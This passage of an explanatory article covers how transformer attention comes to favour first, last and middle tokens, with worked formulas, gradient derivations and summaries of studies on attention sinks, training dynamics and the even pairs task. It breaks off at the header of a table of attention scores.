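# Why attention learns to treat the first, last and middle tokens of an input differently

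## What does it mean for attention to depend on position?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence, by repeatedly letting each element take in information from the others. It does this through attention, which computes a set of weights over the sequence for each element and uses them to form a weighted average. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation, and nearly all current language models descend from it. In a trained model, the weights depend on an element's content, as intended, but also on its position. The first element of an input often receives far more weight than its content would seem to justify, while models tend to make the least use of elements in the middle. This dependence on position comes partly from the training task, partly from the architecture even before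 training, and partly from training itself.

### From tokens to a weighted average

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer replaces each token with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The integer serves only to select a row in a table of trainable numbers. That row, called the token's embedding, is the vector the network works with from then on.

Boué (2025), in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, derives the rest of the mechanism by working backwards from what a token's output should look like. If a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, the first token has no context, so its output is its own vector. The second token's output is a weighted average of two vectors, the third's is a weighted average of three, and each set of weights sums to 1. The weights must be computed from the tokens. Using the dot product of two embeddings (multiply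 matching entries and add up the results) would leave attention with no parameters of its own to learn. Passing both embeddings through the same trainable linear map first would add parameters, but token A would then matter to token B exactly as much as B matters to A. Transformers therefore use two maps. One produces each token's query, which represents the token as a receiver of information, and the other produces its key, which represents it as a possible source. A third map produces the value, the vector that enters the average.

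For the token at position $i$, the whole computation is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n}e^{s_{in}}},\qquad y_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j ,$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are queries, keys and values, $d$ is the number of entries in a query, and the sums run over the tokens that token $i$ may attend to. The number $s_{ij}$ is the attention score and $\alpha_{ij}$ the attention weight. The step from one to the other is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores moderate, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push softmax into a region where the training signal almost vanishes. Only differences between scores count: adding 5 to every score of a query leaves its weights as they were.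 A layer runs several of these computations side by side, called heads, and a model stacks many layers.

For the input "12=", with one token per character, we can compute the attention output at "=" by hand. We use $d=4$, a query of (2, 0, 2, 0) at "=", and keys of (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0) for "1", "2" and "=". The dot products are 2, 0 and 4, and dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives scores of 1, 0 and 2. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 7.39, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output at "=" is (0.910, 0.755).

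### What happens when tokens change places

If the input is "21=" instead of "12=", the keys and values of the two digits swap places, and so do their weights. The three weights are now 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Each weight still multiplies the same value, so the output at "=" is still (0.910, 0.755). *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers*, a 2024 paper on models that add numbers, makes the same observation about swapping any two inputs that precede the token from which the model predicts.

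*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives a short proof of the general result in matrix form. Each query, key and value is computed from its own token alone, so shuffling the input shuffles all three in the same way, and the rows and columns of the score table are shuffled to match. Softmax normalizes each row separately, and the order of the columns doesn't affect the share each token gets. Every token therefore has the same output as before, but in its new position. This property is called permutation equivariance. Adding layers doesn't change this, because the other main component of a layer, a small feed-forward network, treats every position separately and identically. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) describes a transformer with neither a positional encoding nor a mask as order-insensitive.

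### Four routes by which position enters

Position has to come from somewhere other than the bare formula, and there are four places where it can.

An absolute positional encoding adds a position-specific vector to each token's embedding, so the same word has different keys at positions 1 and 9. Vaswani and colleagues built these vectors from sine and cosine waves and found that learned vectors worked almost equally well. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the additive method makes it easy to learn a pattern tied to a fixed position, but hard to learn one that depends on the distance between two tokens, except for whether they are close together.

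Relative encodings instead alter the score according to the distance $i-j$. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a core component of modern transformers. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) explains that the rotation does not change the vectors' lengths, and that its effect on their dot product depends only on the difference between their positions. A simpler method, ALiBi, penalizes distance by adding a term to the score, which *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes as $-(i-j)m$. With $m=0.5$, the weights become 0.111, 0.067 and 0.821 for "12=" and 0.039, 0.175 and 0.786 for "21=", so the two inputs no longer give the same output.

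The causal mask restricts each token to attending to itself and earlier tokens. Language models need it because they learn by predicting each next token, which they must not have access to in advance. The model sets every forbidden score to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that masked attention is not permutation-equivariant, but the mask conveys order indirectly. In the first layer, it has no effect on the final token of "12=", which can attend to every token anyway. Order makes a difference in the second layer, because the first token still holds only its own content while the second holds a mixture of both digits. Swapping the digits changes which digit's token holds the mixture.

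The causal mask alone leaves a strong trace of position, even in a network with random weights. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, checked how often the nearer of two tokens also had the more similar vector. In untrained six-layer models, this happened about half the time for the raw embeddings, as expected by chance, and at least 97% of the time after one causal layer. But the mask can't distinguish positions when all the tokens are identical. If every token is the letter "a", every average of earlier tokens is the same vector. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained small models to recognise even-length strings of a's. Models with only the mask scored 0%, while those with an encoding that alternates between two values scored 100%.

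The last route is the choice of readout position, the position whose final vector the model uses for its prediction. Many classifiers put an artificial CLS token in front of the input and read the answer from it. Their attention has no causal mask, so the CLS token can collect information from the whole input. Language models read from the last token. They often start with an artificial token too, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, but under a causal mask the first token can attend only to itself, so it would be useless as a readout. Reading from a fixed position makes that position special even when nothing else does. For example, if a model reads from the last token, reordering "12=" to "1=2" means the query comes from "2" instead of "=".

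The readout token also keeps part of its own vector, because transformers have residual connections. These add a layer's input to its output:

$$X^{(t)}=X^{(t-1)}+\mathrm{Attn}\big(X^{(t-1)}\big).$$

If the vector of "=" in the first example was (0, 2) before attention, it is (0.910, 2.755) afterwards.

Training adjusts all the maps in the model by gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each number would alter the error, then moves every number a small step in the direction that reduces it. A classifier with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, guesses the class from the sign of its output $f$. The usual measure of its error is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yf})$. An output of 3 gives a loss of 0.05 if the sign is right and 3.05 if it is wrong. Language models use the many-class version, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave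 to the token that came next. Neither loss has a term for attention, so attention weights change only because the maps that produce the queries and keys change.

### Weight, influence and accuracy

Studies of position effects measure several different things, often under the same name, so readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

The most visible of them is a large attention weight in a single layer. The weight shows how much the average emphasizes a token, not how much the token adds to the result. If the value of "=" in the worked example were (0, 0), that token would still hold two thirds of the weight but contribute nothing. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) measures a token's contribution by multiplying its attention weight by the length of its value vector relative to the output, and by the cosine of the angle between the two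 vectors. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives a great deal of attention but contributes very little by this measure. The paper also compared the measure with attention weight in four models by erasing the values of the tokens that each method ranked highest, excluding heavily attended tokens that contribute almost nothing. Erasing the tokens ranked highest by the new measure damaged the predictions more, so it was the better guide to what the models were using.

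Models that take images as well as text show the same gap, with one exception. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines image tokens that receive unusually large weights. In the models where every layer can attend to the whole input, these tokens received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the output vector, and removing them barely changed its direction. In some Gemma-4 layers that can attend only to a limited stretch of the input, the heavily weighted tokens had values of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output's direction substantially. The weight alone therefore does not show how much a token contributes to the output.

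An input token's influence, unlike its attention weight, is how much it affects the final vector at some position after all the layers. Influence can be very uneven even when the weights are equal. Consider three tokens under a causal mask, where each token gives equal weight to every token it can see, and ignore residual connections and value maps. After one layer, the last token is an even mixture of all three. In the second layer it again averages three vectors equally, but the first is all token 1, the second is half token 1, and the third is one third token 1. Token 1 therefore makes up $\tfrac13(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13)=\tfrac{11}{18}$ of the result, or 61%, while token 2 makes up 28% and token 3 only 11%. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out this case for any length and any number of layers.

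*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) measures influence in trained models more directly, by calculating how strongly the probability of the predicted next token responds to a small change in each input embedding. Averaged over 1,000 passages of web text, influence in the ten pretrained models tested often followed a U-shaped curve, high at the start and end of the input and low in the middle.

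In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which was relevant, and varied that document's position. According to Chowdhury's summary, accuracy was high when the relevant document was near the beginning (primacy) or the end (recency) and fell when it was in the middle. The U-shaped pattern in influence may partly explain the one in accuracy, but a model can respond strongly to a token without using it to answer correctly. Chowdhury explicitly declines to treat influence as a direct measure of retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work.

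Position can strongly affect how much attention a token receives. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) ran Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each and measured how much of the last token's attention went to the first. Outside the bottom two layers, the share was often more than half. An even split would have been 0.024%. To get half the weight when the other 4,095 tokens have equal scores, a token needs a score about 8.3 higher than theirs, which gives it about four thousand times the weight of each other token after softmax. Yet the first token is the farthest from the query, and there is seldom any reason to expect it to help predict the 4,097th.

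## What makes training raise or lower an attention score?

A short, exact formula describes how a small change in an attention score affects a classifier's output. It explains which tokens gain attention during training and why attention usually starts to learn later than the output layer.

### The derivative of an attention score

Take a classifier that reads its answer from one query and has a linear output layer. Each token $j$ has an attention weight $\alpha_j$ and a token score $g_j$, which is the output the classifier would give if all the attention rested on that token. The actual output is the weighted average of the token scores:

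$$T=\sum_j \alpha_j g_j .$$

Suppose the attention score $s_k$ of one token rises by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Softmax increases that token's weight by $\alpha_k(1-\alpha_k)\varepsilon$. The weights still have to sum to 1, so every other token $j$ loses $\alpha_j\alpha_k\varepsilon$. Adding up the effects on the output and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial s_k}=\alpha_k(1-\alpha_k)\,g_k-\sum_{j\ne k}\alpha_j\alpha_k\,g_j=\alpha_k\,(g_k-T).$$

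More attention to a token raises the output if its token score is above the current average, and lowers the output if it is below. Whether a higher output is an improvement depends on the label $y$, which is +1 or −1. With the logistic loss and a step size of $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes the attention score by

$$\Delta s_k=\eta\cdot\frac{y}{1+e^{yT}}\cdot\alpha_k\,(g_k-T).$$

Training therefore raises the attention scores of tokens that push the output towards the correct label more than the current average does, and lowers the rest. The fraction in the middle measures how wrong the model is. Its size is 0.5 when the output is 0, and 0.05 when the output has size 3 and the correct sign.

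With three equal attention weights and token scores of 1, 0 and 0, the output is 1/3. The derivative of the output with respect to the attention score is 1/3 × (1 − 1/3) = 2/9 for the first token and 1/3 × (0 − 1/3) = −1/9 for each of the others. If the label is +1 and the step size is 1, the attention scores change by 0.093, −0.046 and −0.046, and the first token's weight rises from 0.333 to 0.365. If the label is −1, the first token's weight falls instead.

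The factor $\alpha_k$ makes attention to a useful token grow slowly at first in long inputs. If the one useful token is among 4,096 with equal weights, the derivative with respect to its score is about 0.00024 instead of 2/9. The derivative peaks when the token holds half the weight, then shrinks as the weight approaches 1.

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the same rule for a head with vector outputs and the cross-entropy loss of language models. It replaces the token score with the dot product of the token's value and the direction in which changing the head's output would increase the loss. If this number is above average for a token, attending more to that token would increase the loss, so gradient descent lowers its attention score.

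In a real model, training can't change each attention score separately. The same query and key maps produce all the scores, so a training step that raises the score of the letter "a" in one string also raises it in every other string with a similar query. Whether a score rises or falls depends on the sum of these effects over the whole training set.

### What attention needs before it can learn

If the output layer is zero, every token score is zero and so is their average. The bracket $(g_k-T)$ is then zero for every token, and attention gets no training signal, however wrong the predictions are. The same is true of any output layer that gives all tokens the same score, because attention can learn only from differences between token scores, and those differences must come from the output layer.

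*Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) described this dependence early on for models that translate words. While the attention weights are still uniform, the model learns which output word tends to occur with which input word, and this knowledge then drives the attention. The model has to learn the word pairs first. When the researchers built training data that made the pairs hard to learn, attention failed too, and the model could not even learn to copy its input.

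Attention can learn while the output layer stays fixed, if that layer is suitable. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) studied gradient descent on the attention parameters alone. They proved that, from a suitable starting point, attention learns to select tokens whose scores, multiplied by the label, are higher than those of their closest competitors. These need not be the best tokens in the input, because training can settle on a local optimum.

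The formula also contains no position. For training to favour a position, the token scores there must match the label better than the token scores elsewhere. Consider strings of three letters, each "a" or "b", where the label is +1 if the first letter is "a" and −1 if it is "b". Even with equal attention weights, the output layer can learn that "a" goes with +1 and "b" with −1, because the first letter is part of the average. Suppose it gives them token scores of 1 and −1. The four strings that begin with "a" then have these derivatives:

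| String | Token scores | Output | Derivatives at positions 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| aab | 1, 1, −1 | 1/3 | 2/9, 2/9, −4/9 |
| aba | 1, −1, 1 | 1/3 | 2/9, −4/9, 2/9 |
| abb | 1, −1, −1 | −1/3 | 4/9, −2/9, −2/9 |
| Average | | | 2/9, −1/9, −1/9 |

For strings that begin with "b", both the derivatives and the label change sign, so the push on each position is the same as for strings that begin with "a". Position 1 gains attention and the other two lose it. But the model can learn this preference only if the keys contain information about position. Without a positional encoding, every "a" in a string has the same attention score, and the pushes on "a" from the two halves of the training set cancel exactly. If the label depended equally on all three letters, the positions would be interchangeable, so their average derivatives would be equal. Each average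 would then be zero, because the derivatives in each string sum to zero.

### Training the two layers in different orders

Because attention needs an informative output layer to learn from, the order in which the layers are trained may matter. In ordinary feed-forward networks, a single gradient step on the first layer is often enough to find useful features, and then only the output layer needs training. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) asked in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* whether attention can be learned the same way.

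The main task is to detect whether a string contains one particular symbol, which the model has to identify from labelled examples. The alphabet has $d$ symbols, and strings can be any length. The model is a nearly minimal transformer with no positional encoding. A CLS token attends to the string, and each symbol has one attention score and one output weight. The model's output is the attention-weighted average of the output weights, minus 1. A perfect solution puts all the attention on the target symbol whenever it occurs, and gives it an output weight of 2 and every other symbol a weight of 0. The output is then 1 if the target is present and −1 if it isn't.

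Training only the output layer or only the attention is not enough. With equal attention, a single target in a string of 50 symbols has a weight of 1/50, so its output weight would have to be 100 to move the output from −1 to 1. A string consisting only of the target would then have an output of 99. If only the attention is trained, then for any fixed output layer there is some target symbol for which no attention scores bring the error close to zero.

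Taking one attention step first does not help with every target, according to their Theorem 1. The model starts with equal attention and any output layer chosen without knowledge of the target. It takes one gradient step of any size on the attention scores, and then gets the best possible output layer for the result. For alphabets of nine or more symbols, there is always a target for which the error stays above a fixed constant. The proof takes the derivative above for each possible target, with respect to that target's own attention score, and shows that these derivatives add up to exactly zero over all possible targets. So for at least one target, the step lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, and the target still gets lost in long strings. This guarantee is modest, since it covers only the worst target and the constant in the proof is just 1/6,912.

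Theorem 2 shows that a different order succeeds for every target: one step on the output layer, one on the attention, then further training of the output layer. Everything starts at zero, so the initial output is −1 for every string, which is wrong only for strings that contain the target. With 50 symbols, the target makes up 4% of such a string on average and each other symbol just under 2%, so after one output step the target's output weight is about twice that of any other symbol. The target's token score is now above average in every string that mixes it with other symbols, so the attention step raises its attention score and lowers all the others. The last phase brings the output weights close to 2 for the target and 0 for the other symbols.

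For 50 symbols, a first step size of 20 and a permitted error of 0.01, the theorem requires an attention step size above 25,000, though the equivalent of 1,000 was enough in the experiments. These used 12,500 training strings and started from small random weights. Han and Ghoshdastidar also tried the schedules on other tasks. In OR, a string is positive if it contains at least one of two target symbols, and in AND it must contain both. In the in-context task, the model must find an earlier copy of the last token and predict the token that followed it. The table gives average test accuracy over 50 runs.

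| Training schedule | One symbol | OR | AND (four heads) | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Output, then attention | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

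On the one-symbol task, taking an attention step too early gave an accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.86 for training the output layer alone. The early step moved attention away from the target, and the output layer could not compensate. The three-phase order also worked on a regression task in which only one of ten tokens matters, and on even pairs, the task of deciding whether a string's first and last letters match.

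Ordinary training of both layers at once succeeded on every task, so the order in which they learn doesn't have to be imposed by hand and largely arises by itself. On the one-symbol task with 50 symbols, the output weights began to separate right away, while attention started to change noticeably only at about step 31 and had nearly finished by step 127.

AND is the exception. A single head cannot express this task, so the model had four. Training only the attention reached an accuracy of 0.94, slightly better than the three-phase schedule, even though that schedule's attention phase was extended here from one step to 1,250. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some heads' random output weights already favoured a target symbol at the start, which gave their attention a useful signal without any output training. When all the weights started at zero, the four heads remained identical and accuracy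 was only 0.68. So attention needs an output layer that distinguishes between tokens, but with several heads, random initial weights can provide this. Language models have many heads in every layer, so the order of learning may matter less for them than for these small classifiers. Han and Ghoshdastidar expect it to matter most in narrow and shallow models.

### An output layer can also learn too much

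Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved the same order earlier, in *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow*. Their model must detect whether two target words both occur in a text. Unlike Han and Ghoshdastidar, they train the query, key and value maps together with the output part, all from random starting values. In the first phase, the output part learns to classify every training text correctly while attention barely changes. This is possible because all the texts have the same length and share one common word, such as "the". If the target words contribute 2 each and the common word −3, the total is 1 when both targets are present and −1 when only one is.

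By then attention is no longer needed for correct answers, but training still changes it because the loss remains large while the model's confidence is low. In the second phase, the two target words attend more to each other and less to the common word, and the loss falls to nearly zero.

Training the output layer may also remove most of the loss before attention has had time to develop. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) tested this in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, using a small next-token task in which only some tokens were informative. They held the share of attention on those tokens fixed, trained the output layer, and calculated how much the loss would fall if the share were slightly higher. When the value and output maps were separate matrices, as in a standard transformer, the loss got close to zero with only 20% of the attention on informative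 tokens, and raising the share beyond 40% reduced it little further. Merging the two matrices into one slowed the learning of the output, so sharper attention continued to reduce the loss over a wider range.

Raising the learning rate of the query and key maps relative to that of the output also moved more attention to the informative tokens, with similar accuracy. Two models that predict equally well can therefore have quite different attention weights, depending only on which part learned faster. A strong preference for a token at one position therefore does not prove that the task required it.

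### How small preferences grow, and sometimes fade

So far the token scores have been fixed while attention changes, but training also changes the values they come from. Agarwal and colleagues show that the update to a token's value is proportional to the attention the token receives. A token that helps more than average gains attention, so its value gets larger corrections and it becomes even more helpful. Training is also concentrated on heavily attended tokens in language models. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) found that gradients at the first token are typically 10 to 100 times as large as the average over the next 31 tokens.

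*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) analyzes this feedback in a model with one fixed target and freely trainable attention scores and values. All the attention weights start equal, while the token scores differ slightly by chance. At first every token score rises at the same rate, but the token with the highest score gains a little attention, so its value soon learns faster than the others. The initial ranking never changes, and in the limit the token that started with the highest score holds all the attention weight. Training the attention scores and values together causes this concentration, even though an even spread of attention could have solved the task just as well.

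This outcome may not occur when the same embeddings serve many different inputs. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer model that predicts the next token in random sequences where one token is much more common than the rest. All weights start close to zero, where the derivative for attention is nearly zero, so the embeddings and output layer grow first. They initially learn little more than how common each token is. Attention then grows rapidly and shifts towards the most frequent token, whatever the query. Meanwhile, the embeddings of frequent and rare tokens move apart, which weakens this preference. The model then begins to distinguish the rarer tokens, and the cycle repeats.

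One experiment used four tokens, the most common of which made up 75% of the sequence in the long run. Attention from every query to that token rose between steps 350 and 550, and afterwards the other tokens attended to it less. One-layer models trained on Wikipedia text and on simple children's stories also attended at first to frequent tokens such as "the", "a" and whitespace. For one less common word, "continue", attention went to whitespace, spread out again and finally settled on the word itself. A model can therefore strongly favor a token early in training and no longer favor it by the end.

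The proofs by Han and Ghoshdastidar, Yang and colleagues, and *Focus and Dilution* concern a single attention layer with one head, a linear output and no residual connection. They use plain gradient descent or its continuous limit, gradient flow, whereas language models usually train with adaptive optimizers on small random batches. None of the three models has a positional encoding or a causal mask, so attention can learn to favour a symbol but not a position in the input. In the two classification tasks the label depends only on which symbols occur, and in *Focus and Dilution* the next token depends only on the current one.

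## How does a classifier learn to compare the first token with the last?

Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, analyze a classifier with one attention layer and embeddings that include each letter's position. Its main task is even pairs, in which the correct answer depends only on the first and last letters of a string. All its weights start at zero, so no position has an advantage initially, and we can compute by hand how the differences between positions arise.

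### Why even pairs is a comparison of two letters

In the even pairs task, a string of a's and b's has the label +1 if "ab" and "ba" together occur an even number of times, and −1 otherwise. The neighbouring pairs in "aabba" are aa, ab, bb and ba, which include one "ab" and one "ba", so the label is +1. The count is even exactly when the string begins and ends with the same letter, because each "ab" or "ba" marks a change of letter, and an even number of changes brings the string back to its first letter. "aabb" has only one change, so it ends on the other letter and its label is −1. A one-letter string has no pairs, and zero is even, so its label is always +1, which matters a great deal for training.

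In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) tested neural networks on 15 tasks, including even pairs, and noted that only the first and last letters affect the label in that task. In parity, the task of saying whether the number of b's is even or odd, changing any letter changes the label. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on both tasks and found that the transformers did well on even pairs and poorly on parity.

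Although only two letters matter, a classifier can't treat them separately. Suppose the strings are two letters long and each position always has an attention weight of one half. The output for "aa" is then half the token score of "a" at position 1 plus half the token score of "a" at position 2. The outputs for "aa" and "bb" add up to half the sum of all four token scores, and so do the outputs for "ab" and "ba". But the first two outputs should be positive and the other two negative, so the sums can't be equal. The same contradiction arises in longer strings and with any other weights that depend on position alone. A classifier therefore can't solve the task by always attending more to the first position, or to both ends. Its attention weights have to depend on whether the two letters match.

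### A table entry for every letter at every position

Huang and colleagues give each letter a separate embedding at each position. The embedding of "a" at position $\ell$ has a 1 in entry $2\ell-1$ and zeros elsewhere. For "b", the 1 is in entry $2\ell$. If the longest strings have six letters, each embedding has 12 entries, and "aabba" becomes five vectors with their 1s in entries 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9. These vectors are orthogonal (the dot product of any two is zero), so a training step can change how the model handles "a" at position 1 without changing how it handles "a" at position 2.

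The query comes from the last token of the string, and the model has neither a CLS token nor a residual connection. Huang and colleagues merge the value map and the output layer into a single vector, and the query and key maps into a single matrix. With these embeddings, both are simply tables. The vector lists a token score for every letter at every position. The matrix lists an attention score for every combination of key and query, such as "a at position 1" with "b at position 5". For a string of $L$ letters the output is

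$$T=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\alpha_\ell\,g_\ell,\qquad \alpha_\ell=\frac{e^{s_\ell/\lambda}}{\sum_{n=1}^{L}e^{s_n/\lambda}},$$

where the token scores $g_\ell$ and the attention scores $s_\ell$ come from the two tables. The constant $\lambda$ takes the place of $\sqrt d$ in ordinary attention. The query's position is the length of the string, so strings of five and six letters use different parts of the attention table. The model has to learn the comparison separately for each length, while all lengths share the same token scores.

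The training set contains every string up to a maximum length $L_{\max}$. The loss averages the logistic loss over all strings of each length, then adds up these averages, so the two one-letter strings together count as much as all 64 six-letter strings. Training uses plain gradient descent with a step size of $\eta$ for the token scores and, at first, $\eta\lambda$ for the attention scores. The extra $\lambda$ cancels a factor of $1/\lambda$ in the gradient. Huang and colleagues compare this larger early step to the behaviour of the adaptive optimizer Adam.

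One training step changes the token score of the letter $w$ at position $\ell$ by

$$\Delta g_\ell^{w}=\eta\sum_{L=\ell}^{L_{\max}}\frac{1}{2^{L}}\sum_{X}\frac{y}{1+e^{yT}}\,\alpha_\ell ,$$

where the inner sum runs over the strings $X$ of length $L$ that have $w$ at position $\ell$. The change in an attention score is $\eta/2^L$ times a similar sum, over the strings of one length that contain both the key and the query. Each term has the extra factor $(g_\ell-T)$, as in the general gradient formula.

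Swapping every "a" for a "b" and every "b" for an "a" leaves all labels unchanged, and both letters start from the same values. Training therefore gives both letters the same token score at any given position, so a single number per position, $g_\ell$, describes both. Huang and colleagues prove this by changing only the letter at position $\ell$. That argument fails when $\ell$ is the last position, because the label changes too, but swapping all the letters at once covers that case.

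### Step 1: one-letter strings lift the first position

Before training, every token score is zero, so every output is zero and the fraction $1/(1+e^{yT})$ is ½ for every string.

The string "a" has the label +1, and its only letter receives all the attention. The string makes up half of its length group, so it raises the token score of the first position by $\eta\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times1=\eta/4$. The string "b" does the same for the other letter.

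Longer strings have no effect at this point because their pushes cancel. Among the two-letter strings, for example, "a" occurs at position 2 in "aa", labelled +1, and in "ba", labelled −1, and the two push equally hard in opposite directions. The same happens for every letter, position and length from two upwards, because half of the strings with that letter in that position have matching ends and half don't. A single letter therefore doesn't help predict the label, as we would expect from the addition argument above.

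The attention scores don't change either, because the token scores are still equal. After the first step, the token score is $\eta/4$ at position 1 and zero everywhere else. Position 1 has a higher score only because one-letter strings are always positive, not because of any comparison between the first and last letters.

Without the one-letter strings, all the token scores would still be zero after the first step and every later one, so the model would never start learning. Huang and colleagues encountered this kind of vanishing gradient when they trained the same sort of model on parity. At each step, that model compares the last letter with one particular earlier letter, and none of the training strings for these steps has just one letter. Training directly on those strings failed, but the model learned when they added the even pairs task on shorter strings, including one-letter ones.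 Random starting weights would also break the tie between token scores, but when the weights start at zero, something in the data has to break it.

### Step 2: the later positions turn negative

After step 1, every string has a positive output. With equal attention weights, a string of $L$ letters has the output $\eta/(4L)$. For $\eta=0.1$ this is 0.025 for one letter, 0.0125 for two and 0.0042 for six. The model now leans slightly the right way on strings with matching ends and slightly the wrong way on the others. The errors, and with them the gradients, are no longer equal. For small outputs,

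$$\frac{1}{1+e^{yT}}\approx\frac12-\frac{yT}{4},$$

which gives 0.4969 for "aa" and "bb" and 0.5031 for "ab" and "ba".

The pushes on "a" at position 2 therefore no longer cancel. The letter occurs equally often with both labels, but the strings labelled −1 have slightly larger errors, so they lower its token score more than the strings labelled +1 raise it. The two-letter strings change the score by $0.1\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac12\times(0.4969-0.5031)$, or about −0.000078, and each longer length adds a smaller negative amount for the same reason.

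To leading order, strings of length $L$ contribute $-\eta^2/(32L^2)$ to the token score of each position from the second onwards. One factor of $1/L$ is the attention weight. The other comes from the output, which is also smaller in longer strings. Adding up all the lengths that are long enough to contain the position gives

$$g_\ell\approx-\frac{\eta^2}{32}\sum_{L=\ell}^{L_{\max}}\frac{1}{L^2}\qquad(\ell\ge2).$$

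The first position gains almost another $\eta/4$ from the one-letter strings and ends up at

$$g_1\approx\frac{\eta}{2}-\frac{\eta^2}{32}\sum_{L=1}^{L_{\max}}\frac{1}{L^2}.$$

These constants follow from the gradient formula. In their appendix, Huang and colleagues put the later token scores at or below $-\eta^2/(4\ell^2)$, which is several times too far from zero, but the signs and order are correct.

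The table shows the token scores after two steps with $\eta=0.1$. The last column repeats the calculation for a training set of only one-letter and six-letter strings, with both lengths again weighted equally.

| Position | Lengths that contain it | Token score, lengths 1 to 6 | Token score, lengths 1 and 6 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 6 | 0.04953 | 0.04968 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | −0.000154 | −0.000009 |
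| 3 | 3 to 6 | −0.000075 | −0.000009 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | −0.000041 | −0.000009 |
| 5 | 5 and 6 | −0.000021 | −0.000009 |
| 6 | 6 | −0.000009 | −0.000009 |

Position 2 falls about twice as far as position 3. The gap between them, 0.000078, comes entirely from the two-letter strings, which have no third position. When the training set has only one-letter and six-letter strings, positions 2 to 6 all have the same token score, even though the labeling rule is the same. The ranking of the later positions therefore comes from the mix of lengths in the training set, not from the label.

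The weight each length gets in the loss also matters. If every string had equal weight, rather than every length, the long strings would dominate because there are more of them, and position 2 would be only about 20% further below zero than position 3.

### How attention begins to compare

The second step is also when the attention scores first change, because the token scores now differ. Position 1 has a token score of $\eta/4$, the others have zero, and the output, $\eta/(4L)$, lies between the two.

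Consider the two-letter strings that end in "a". The key "a at position 1" occurs only in "aa", which has the label +1. Its token score is above the output, so more attention to it would help, and its attention score rises by

$$0.1\times\tfrac14\times0.4969\times\tfrac12\times(0.025-0.0125)\approx0.000078.$$

The key "b at position 1" occurs only in "ba", which has the label −1. More attention to it would raise an output that should be negative, so its attention score falls by about 0.000079. In strings of length $L$, the first token's attention score rises by roughly $\eta^2(L-1)/(32L^2)$ when it matches the last token and falls by roughly the same amount when it doesn't.

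For a letter in the middle, the pushes to raise and lower attention nearly cancel. Among the four-letter strings that end in "a", those with "a" at position 2 are equally likely to begin with "a" or "b". The "a" at position 2 has a token score of zero, which is below the output, so more attention to it would lower the output. A lower output would hurt when the ends match and help when they differ. Strings with different ends have slightly larger errors, so a small net rise of about $\eta^3/(256L^3)$ remains, and it is the same whether the middle letter is "a" or "b".

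In the third step, small differences also appear between the middle positions. Because the errors are larger on strings that need a lower output, attention moves slightly more towards the tokens with the lowest scores, and position 2 has the lowest of all. These are the attention scores for a four-letter string after three steps, with $\eta=0.1$, $L_{\max}=6$ and $\lambda=36$:

| Key | Attention score, in millionths |
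|---|---|
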